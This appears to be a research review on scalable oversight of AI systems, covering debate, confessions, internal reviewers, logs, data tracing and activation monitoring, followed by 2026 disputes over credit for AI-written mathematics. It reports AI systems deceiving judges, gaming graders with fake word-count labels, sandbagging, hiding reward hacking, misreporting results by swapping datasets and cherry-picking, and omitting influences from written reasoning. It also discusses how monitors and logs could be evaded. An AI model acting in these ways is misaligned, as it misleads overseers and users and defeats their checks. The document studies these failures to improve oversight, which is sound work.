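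According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength between overseer and agent. The success rate fell in every game as the agent grew stronger.

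### Training the models that do the explaining

All of these debaters and consultants were ordinary models following instructions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, instead trained a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that had to convince a small verifier. The solutions had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and wrong when it was in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, then trained the prover against it.

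Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution, and let *q* be 1 if the solution is right or wrong as the role requires and 0 otherwise. The reward *r* satisfies

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all scores *v*₁ and *v*₂, and *r*(*v*, 1) rises with *v*.

A helpful prover therefore gets a higher reward for a clumsy correct solution than for the most convincing wrong one, and persuasiveness matters only when comparing correct solutions. This removes the incentive that led models to mislead people in Wen and colleagues' experiment. However, developers need an answer key to compute *q*.

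Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training used no human judgements. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training made the prover better at deceiving them. A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems but wrote solutions that people found hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by making solutions easier to check a "legibility tax".

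More recent experiments no longer use an answer key and instead train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge scores answers unaided. With debate, the agent reached a higher peak accuracy and did not show the later decline that occurs when an agent starts exploiting its judge. This is the most direct evidence so far that an opponent can make a fallible judge harder to exploit during training.

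In another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical reasoning with a weaker judge. The agent's answers became more accurate, but its critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious criticisms. A critic rewarded for being believed is an agent with a fallible overseer, so the informed oversight problem applies to the critic too. The problem is smaller for the critic if its criticisms are easier to check than the agent's answers, as when a critic alleging plagiarism names the copied source.

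### People who trust the model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable assistant while answering hard questions. They did better than either the assistant or people alone. This early result suggested that people might not need opponents or critics at all.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's could account for much of their success. Someone who knows 20% of the answers and accepts those of a model that is right 75% of the time on the rest will score 80% without judging any of the model's arguments. Their advantage over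 the model alone disappears if the model also knows that 20%.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few people could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its initial answer was right on three of the four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but would have scored 75% by accepting every initial answer.

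An overseer who accepts everything catches no errors, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure for training. A better measure is the share of wrong answers the overseer catches, which can be calculated from the study's counts. Each participant faced one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 still got it right, a catch rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy of 71% then implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. With the earlier scores of 0.9 for bad work that passes and 0.7 for honest work, an agent facing such an overseer would average 0.56 for bad work and 0.57 for honest work, so it would have almost no incentive to be honest. The 37.5% also overstates how well participants caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases the model had changed its answer during the conversation, and in only 40 did participants reach the right answer by drawing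 out contradictions or piecing information together.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but these participants did better on the questions where the model was wrong, much as Kenton and colleagues found with model judges. The comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

A second study gave people more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of six research questions written by GPT-4. Average accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, compared with 75% for the model. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. When the model's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one of the six research questions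 was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but often fewer than half were.

### Disagreement between models from different families

A second model can also help without writing anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer, and measured how improbable the second model found each token. For an answer *y* of T tokens, with *p* the second model's probabilities, their measure is

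CMP = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) ).

If the second model gives each token of a four-token answer a probability of 0.9, CMP is about 1.1. If it gives one token a probability of 0.001 instead, perhaps because the answer contains a wrong date, CMP rises to about 6.1. The score is useful for detecting confident errors, which the first model's own probabilities do not indicate.

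Gorbett and Jana report how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would give 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, CMP averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Pairs of similarly sized models from different developers did as well as pairs with a much stronger checker, and one of the best scores, 0.90, came from two models with seven billion parameters each. Models with different training seem to make different mistakes.

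The checker's strength did matter on TriviaQA, where models have to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Pairs in which the checker was much more accurate than the other model averaged 0.78, and more evenly matched pairs averaged 0.59. One pair with almost equal accuracy scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. If neither model has learned a fact, the second has no basis for assigning a low probability to the first one's error.

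Gorbett and Jana tested only small models, up to about eight billion parameters, and didn't train an agent against the signal. An agent rewarded for low CMP could learn to write whatever the second model predicts. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers takes more compute, but it worked much better than CMP on grade-school mathematics, at 0.90 against 0.62.

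### Helping a judge of originality

The best debate results, those of Khan and colleagues, depend on giving both debaters the story, so that the honest one always has the evidence and only has to choose the right passage. For a copied essay, this would mean giving Bob the source and withholding it only from the judge. Plagiarism cases usually differ, since the agent may have the source while neither Bob nor the judge knows which text it is. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to debates that draw on a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature.

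By Gupta and Pruthi's figures, a debater or critic that made the recognition of copying perfect would raise the share of copies caught in their two successful searches from 51% to 57% and from 69% to 78%. A perfect search with no improvement in recognition would raise both to 89%. An aid that only argues about the essay therefore helps much less than one that searches for the source.

The method behind CriticGPT could help to train such a searcher. Developers can plant copied material in a text, as contractors planted bugs in code, and reward the searcher for naming the right source. The merged papers from the PAN competition are ready-made examples. False accusations would be less of a problem than in code review, because a judge can compare the text with the named document, whereas dismissing an imaginary bug may take an expert. But the searcher would practise only on the kinds of copying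 that the developers thought to plant.

Making solutions easy to check does not help the judge detect plagiarism, because a copied proof can be as easy to follow as a new one. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately measure legibility without considering how the prover arrived at a solution.

Judges of originality can also be too deferential. If nine essays in ten are original, a judge who assumes that every essay is original will be right 90% of the time but catch no copies. Gupta and Pruthi's instruction to presume plagiarism biases judges the other way. An experiment could tell one group of experts to presume plagiarism and another to presume originality, then have both judge the same mixture of original essays and known copies. This would show how many more copies the suspicious group catches and how many original essays it wrongly flags.

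When a second model is used to check for plagiarism, agreement between the models is more suspicious than disagreement. A second model that has memorised the source will assign an unusually high probability to a verbatim copy, but it may assign a low probability to a new idea. An overseer who marked down improbable essays would therefore penalise originality. Marking down highly probable essays would catch some verbatim copies, but it would also penalise unplagiarised essays written in conventional prose. It would miss thoroughly reworded copies and copies of any source that the second model had not been trained on.

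## Experiments: letting the overseer see how the output was made

The critics and debaters in these experiments could argue only about what the agent had written. In 2016, Christiano thought the most plausible remedy was for the agent to show its work. This would give the overseer *process access*, the ability to see how the agent made the output as well as the output itself. Researchers have since tried asking models what they did, recording what they do, searching their training data, and reading their written reasoning and the activity inside the network.

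### Confessions

An agent that discloses bad work normally loses reward for it, which is why simple reports fail. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that removes this penalty. After answering, the agent receives a message requesting a *confession*, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. The answer's reward depends on correctness, style, safety and so on. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the answer's reward. An agent that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and gets more for admitting it.

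OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as the chance that both things happen, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model had misbehaved in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

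The most informative test used a judge that the model could fool. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the rules. The same judge also scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly every failure.

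Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing what the model has to do for each reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding problem passes the tests 10% of the time, while an attempt to cheat the tests succeeds 50% of the time. Cheating then earns more. A false denial might also fool the confession judge 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more than denying. In general, confession training favours honesty when

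*h* > *d*,

where *h* is the chance that the judge rewards a true admission and *d* the chance that it rewards a false denial. The judge does not need to know beforehand whether the model misbehaved.

Plagiarism makes *d* large, because a judge who cannot find the source has to reward a plagiarist's claim of originality as much as an honest writer's. Developers could get around this by giving a higher reward for naming a source that matches the essay than for any denial of copying. This bonus should not encourage copying the way a high λ did, because the confession's reward does not affect the essay.

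#### What confessions miss

When the model failed to confess, it was usually confused, because the instructions were ambiguous or it had not noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a later training run. Training made the model more likely to list its misbehaviour as a failure to follow instructions, but results got worse on a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly). In this test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit.

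A confession can also omit things because its form is fixed. Barak and colleagues note that a model might honestly answer every question and still not mention something that nobody thought to ask about. Taylor and colleagues had the same worry about reports in 2016, since a list of sources would not reveal a hidden message.

An agent that reproduces a passage it absorbed in training may not know that it is copying, so even an honest agent might not report it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) give a more general reason to doubt how well models know themselves. They asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or misuse a tool, then measured how often the models did so. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was close to zero, at 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers to the same question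 about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Confessing is easier than predicting, because the model can look back at its answer and at the internal states that produced it. Barak and colleagues expect this access to help, but they had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about those of other models.

#### Half of the 2016 proposal

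Confessions resemble the 2016 variant that trained the essay and the report on separate rewards. In that variant, however, the overseer read the report before scoring the essay, so disclosed copying earned less than original work. With confessions, a copied essay still earns a reward of 0.9 after the agent confesses, so training still favours plagiarism.

OpenAI accepts this limit and presents confessions as a way to expose bad behaviour, not to prevent it. Developers could use them to find tasks where cheating is rewarded, then fix the scoring. If they instead lowered the reward for answers in which the model confessed a fault, training would again favour unreported faults.

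### A reviewer inside the agent

Confession training adjusts the same internal settings that the model uses to write its answers. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) instead train a small add-on to the network to review answers. The add-on is switched on only after the model has written its answer, so it cannot affect that answer, and it has access to the model's internal states during the review. This is close to Christiano's idea of a second model that reads the agent's computation, but the reviewer does not have to learn to understand that computation from outside.

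To make training examples, Dietz and colleagues had models answer the same task under neutral instructions and under instructions that invited a fault, such as flattery. A stronger model wrote the reviews after seeing both answers, which gave it information that an ordinary reviewer would lack.

They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations in brackets, even when irrelevant. An outsider who has never heard of the quirk has little reason to see such a remark as an attempt to gain reward.

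| Reviewer | Bad answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the add-on | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The add-on | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The add-on, trained without examples of reward hacking or related faults | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The reviews often named the quirk that the model had exploited. This is evidence that the add-on reports information held in the model and does not merely predict what a human reader would conclude. Such prediction was the central worry about reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. However, the gap between 46.1% and 96.6% overstates the value of access to the model's internals, because the ordinary model had no training as a reviewer. The best version of the add-on also reprocesses the answer with its own changes switched on. Versions that read the model's unaltered internal states were 85% to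 87% accurate overall, compared with 96% for the best version.

Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four ways of asking for the review. They also did not use the reviews as a reward, so they did not test whether an agent would learn to get past the add-on.

### Logs and code

An overseer can also record what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much such records help with AI research. They studied two freely available systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write up the results as papers.

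Luo and colleagues' research task was to learn a hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes into two groups. In one test, they reversed 20% or 30% of the correct labels at random, so honest work could hardly score above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. It had replaced the dataset with a smaller or self-made one, and it did not always mention this in its papers.

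Another test examined how a system chooses which of its experiments to report. Luo and colleagues gave the system five candidates and swapped their results on the final test data, so that the candidate with the worst results in training had the best final result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Choosing an experiment by its final test result makes the method look better than it is, and someone who reads only the finished paper can't see the four rejected experiments.

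Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of fault. For each kind, they gave it 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. It worked either from the paper alone or from the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Faulty projects caught, paper alone → full record | Sound projects wrongly flagged, paper alone → full record |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on unsuitable or easy datasets | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
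| Letting test data leak into training | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Choosing a flattering measure of success | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Reporting only the best result | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

With the paper alone, 51.4% of the model's verdicts were right, about the same as guessing. The full record raised this to 74.0%. The effect on an agent in training would be larger than this gain in accuracy suggests. Under the earlier scores of 0.9 for bad work that passes and 0.7 for honest work, a judge with only the paper would give faulty work 0.48 on average and sound work 0.39. It would therefore train the agent to do faulty research. With the logs and code, faulty work would average 0.20 and sound work 0.49.

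These rates depend on the logs being truthful. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand and changed the logs to match. An agent that writes its own log could leave a fault out, and training against this judge would reward it for doing so. The log therefore has to come from software the agent cannot alter. Luo and colleagues also warn that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs.

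A reliable log could greatly narrow the search for plagiarised sources. If it shows that the agent opened 200 documents while writing an essay, the overseer can compare the essay with those 200 instead of a hundred million. In the oracle model, a complete list of the agent's queries would contain the secret string *z*, so the overseer could quickly detect the cheating. But a log of the writing session does not show what the agent memorised in earlier training.

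### Tracing text to the training data

Developers have their models' training data, so they can search it for the source of a copied passage. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents the first system that does this within seconds for a model's full training data. It works on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose public training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

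OLMoTrace depends on a sorted index. Imagine listing the text that starts at every position in the training data and putting the whole list in alphabetical order. To find the longest match for a phrase, the system looks up where the phrase would belong in the list and checks its neighbours. Repeatedly halving a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes only a little over 40 steps. OLMoTrace then does the following:

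1. It finds every stretch of the model's answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judged by how rare their tokens are. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the test, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation.

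The steps up to retrieving the documents, which were the most demanding part of the process, took 4.46 seconds on average. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the system traced the line "I'm going on an adventure" to Hobbit fan fiction. The top-ranked documents were often only loosely related to the answer, averaging 1.82 on a relevance scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output.

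Rewording can defeat this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming the variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other programs share. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points lower than the rival's.

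Verbatim matches also tend to fall in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran the same kind of trace on an OLMo model's moral judgements and found little copying overall. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference.

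#### Influence and resemblance

Some researchers try to measure *influence*, meaning how much a training document changed what the model later wrote. For a document D and an output *y*, it can be defined as

log *p*(*y* | *x*, trained with D) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, trained without D).

Computing this exactly would mean retraining the model without each document in turn, so researchers approximate it. *TRAK* (2023) tested one approximation on facts that a language model got right only after further training on a set of abstracts, which meant the facts must have come from those abstracts. Liu and colleagues consider that the older influence methods need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens. According to *DebugLM* (2026), the estimates also become unstable when a model is trained in several stages with different data and aims, as modern models are.

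Even a perfect measure of influence could miss a plagiarised source. If the training data contain a thousand copies of an essay, removing one hardly changes the model, so each copy has almost no influence by itself.

Newer methods often look for similar meaning instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one that converts the model's internal representation of a passage into a form comparable with the training texts, then retrieves the closest ones. The paper notes that the resulting scores do not come from the model's own computation. They show which texts resemble the output but not which ones the model used.

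In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well such methods find the source of a fact. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist and trained nine language models further on them. They asked the models questions whose answers appeared only in those articles, and had each tracing method rank the articles by how well they supported the answer. Some decoys had the same topic and much of the same wording as a true source but lacked the relevant fact.

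The best method was a ranker that Li and colleagues trained on known pairs of answers and sources. It put a true source in its top ten for 77.2% of plain questions, compared with 55.7% for ordinary search by meaning. For questions that referred to the fact indirectly, through a description or several steps, the figures fell to 17.7% and 12.0%. On the two larger models for which Li and colleagues give full results, counting shared wording almost never found the source, even for plain questions.

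So tracing can find the source of some facts that a model restates in its own words, at least in a small collection of documents. Arguments and methods, which *DataDignity* did not test, are harder to trace to a single document than invented facts. Rewording also weakens a coarser kind of tracing, which identifies only the model that wrote a text. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) identified the right model for 98.7% of passages on financial risk, but for only 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style.

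*DebugLM* links each part of the training data to a tag during training, rather than searching the data afterwards, so that the model can later output the tag. The tag identifies a body of data, which would narrow the search for a plagiarised source, but the overseer might still have to search within that data.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An overseer can read it for signs of copying or cheating, but it may leave out what determined the answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model influenced by the hint mentions it. Dietz and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time. Rewarding the model for its final answers did not raise the figure above 28%.

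A model could leave out a plagiarised source in the same way. And if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks clean, the model can learn to hide its misconduct while continuing it.

Unlike a confession, written reasoning can reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues compared the two by having a second model use each to detect influences such as hints. In many cases the second model did worse with the confession than with the written reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped. They note that these tests suited confessions badly, because being influenced by a hint is not necessarily misconduct.

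Newer models may reveal less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet does. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade as the systems develop. Confessions may be less exposed to this problem, because OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had written no chain of thought.

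### Internal states

If a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, the overseer has to examine the network's activations, which a human reader cannot interpret.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate them into text with two copies of the model. The first, V, turns a set of activations *h* into a written description. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations:

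*h* → V(*h*) → R(V(*h*)).

Training rewards the pair when the recovered activations are close to the originals. Developers don't know what the model was really thinking, and this training doesn't require them to.

This scheme resembles the proposal to reward a reporter when a second AI finds its answers useful. It has the same weakness, since V could hide information in its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but they found that the descriptions read as plausible and became more informative as training went on.

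In Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings from these checks with other methods. In another test, AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them.

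A *probe* is a simpler tool: a small classifier trained to recognise one pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies attempts to exploit a reward, and probes that detect it while the model is working. Probes use little enough compute to run on a large scale. But as Dietz and colleagues point out, detecting each new property requires new examples, and a probe gives no explanation. A probe might catch an agent whose activations represent its copying as cheating, but an agent that copies unknowingly may produce no such signal.

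According to Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. It has turned towards work that could help with safety at once or within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding its causes. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

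Evidence on whether a model's internal states can reveal a text's source is limited. In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues also tried to identify the source by looking for the article that, when the model reads it, produces activations pointing towards the answer. Combining this method with a search by meaning beat the better of the two alone by only 2 percentage points on average. The activations helped most when many of the question's words were replaced with unrelated ones, which made the wording a poor guide to the source.

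## Case reports: credit for AI-written mathematics in 2026

Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so a proof that passes establishes its formal statement. It checks only the logic, so a valid proof passes whether its author invented the ideas, read them in an old paper or took them from a colleague's draft. Lean therefore makes an overseer very hard to fool about a proof's correctness but doesn't help them judge its originality.

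A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim made in words. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, five experts who reviewed an AI-written proof, consider this the hard part for such a problem (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). They also had to judge whether the proof credited earlier work fairly, which a computer did not settle. Several other results that OpenAI published in 2026 raised the same question about credit.

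### Ten results in August

In early August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI-written solutions to ten open problems. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts and Lean versions and took responsibility for their correctness. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes OpenAI's argument that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about, and that claiming human authorship of a machine's proof would misrepresent its origin.

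The first complaint was that OpenAI had presented an already published idea as new. One of the ten results improves the best estimate of how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Mathematicians obtain such estimates with special functions named after Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. The first idea OpenAI presented as new was to apply a standard tool, the Mellin transform, to these functions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, pointed out in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that this idea features prominently in a 2016 paper of his, which OpenAI did not cite. He had found his paper at the top of the results when he searched Google for the two names and the tool together.

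Anyone can check this complaint by comparing the two texts. The 2016 paper is a certificate, in the sense used earlier, that the idea was not new, but it doesn't show how the idea got into OpenAI's proof. Miller was sure that OpenAI had trained its models on his paper, and asked what else could explain the resemblance. But the system might have worked out the step independently, or read the paper on the web while looking for a proof. Miller suggested that OpenAI had either been careless about citations or, as he preferred to believe, built a system that had absorbed the literature too thoroughly to find the right ones.

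Another of the ten results concerns groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is *sofic* if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. OpenAI's system found a group that is not sofic. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The Rényi Institute in Budapest, which employs Gábor Kun, one of the mathematicians concerned, also states that the proof relies crucially on his earlier results and his joint work with Andreas Thom.

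Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he objected to the publicity. OpenAI had announced that there had been "no progress on the main result" for at least a decade on each of the ten problems, but the two papers showed that people had not been stuck on this one. OpenAI later changed the wording. Thom, whose work the proof uses, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

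Miller told Scientific American that the pattern pointed to research misconduct, which remains an allegation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week. On 16 August, Miller wrote that he still had no answer from OpenAI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, had already called for action on the challenges that AI poses to mathematical research. Miller noted that OpenAI's announcement acknowledged the declaration, but he thought OpenAI's citations fell well short.

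Henry Yuen reacted differently when OpenAI's system extended his doctoral work. He had proved in 2016 that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once shrinks as the number of copies grows, and OpenAI's proof shows that it shrinks exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) was gratified that the proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped. He thought the further techniques were "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in neighbouring fields, but he could not say what had led the system to them. The write-up introduced its central step deep in the paper without comment, and he gained no understanding from the Lean version. If a paper does not point out its central idea, readers will also find it hard to notice that someone else had the idea first.

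### A rumour and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one settles it. In versions A and B, the statement to prove is that the flow always stays smooth. In C and D, it is that the flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it.

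On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved C and D. According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a related result 12 hours earlier. They had proved a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which leave out friction, again with a smooth force. Buckmaster credited the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. He and Alpöge had carried it through using language models from several companies, including OpenAI.

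Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. He also said their drafts had gone into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. But he had not seen OpenAI's proof, and he said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. Later accounts were blunter, including The Week's *Proof* (2026), which summarised an article in which the columnist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that the pair say the proof "ripped off their unpublished work".

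OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account:

- On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They then set a new model to work on all the open ones. They realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge.
- Separate groups of agents received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some worked on A and B and others on C and D.
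- Nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- A group of around 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

Both sides agree that a rumour came first, but they disagree about what it revealed. On OpenAI's account, the researchers learned only that somebody had succeeded. Even that helps a company decide where to use its computing power. Buckmaster thought it suspicious that OpenAI had solved the version with an outside force, since he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. OpenAI says it tried every version of the problem.

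OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and said that no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Both statements can be true, because a model could have absorbed the drafts in training without anyone at the company looking at them. De-identification would make this harder to check by removing the pair's names from the drafts, although OpenAI could still search the data for distinctive passages.

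OpenAI also argued that the proofs differ significantly. It recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the Euler problem with an outside force. Its own agents had solved the version without a force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved, so OpenAI's system can't have copied that result from them. Differences between the finished proofs are weaker evidence about whether the system borrowed an approach.

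As of mid-October, no independent evidence had settled the dispute. Tufekci asked whether OpenAI would "even be able to tell" if its model had borrowed the work. Although OpenAI controls the model, the training data and the logs, its statement does not rule out borrowing. OpenAI's position is close to that of the overseer in Christiano's example.

### Hundreds of results in October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, or about 156. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for new mathematics.

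Lean can check hundreds of proofs, but someone who knows the literature has to look for missing credit in each paper. There were few records that might help them. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, with a condensed summary of the model's attempts instead of the full reasoning.

Some mathematicians objected to the labour this creates. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* was written before a Caltech event where participants would use AI to tackle research problems. It complains that mathematicians have to verify, explain and sometimes discredit the companies' results without pay or credit. It also accuses AI companies of research misconduct, but links to Scientific American's report on the August complaints for that charge, so the letter isn't independent evidence of further cases.

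### The Yang–Mills committee

In the Yang–Mills case, reviewers outside OpenAI reached a finding about credit. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and half of another Millennium problem is to show that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced an AI-written proof of this on 26 October. Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that only five experts could read it at first.

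On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that they were checking whether the Lean proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. By 12 November they had affirmed the Lean proof, but the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

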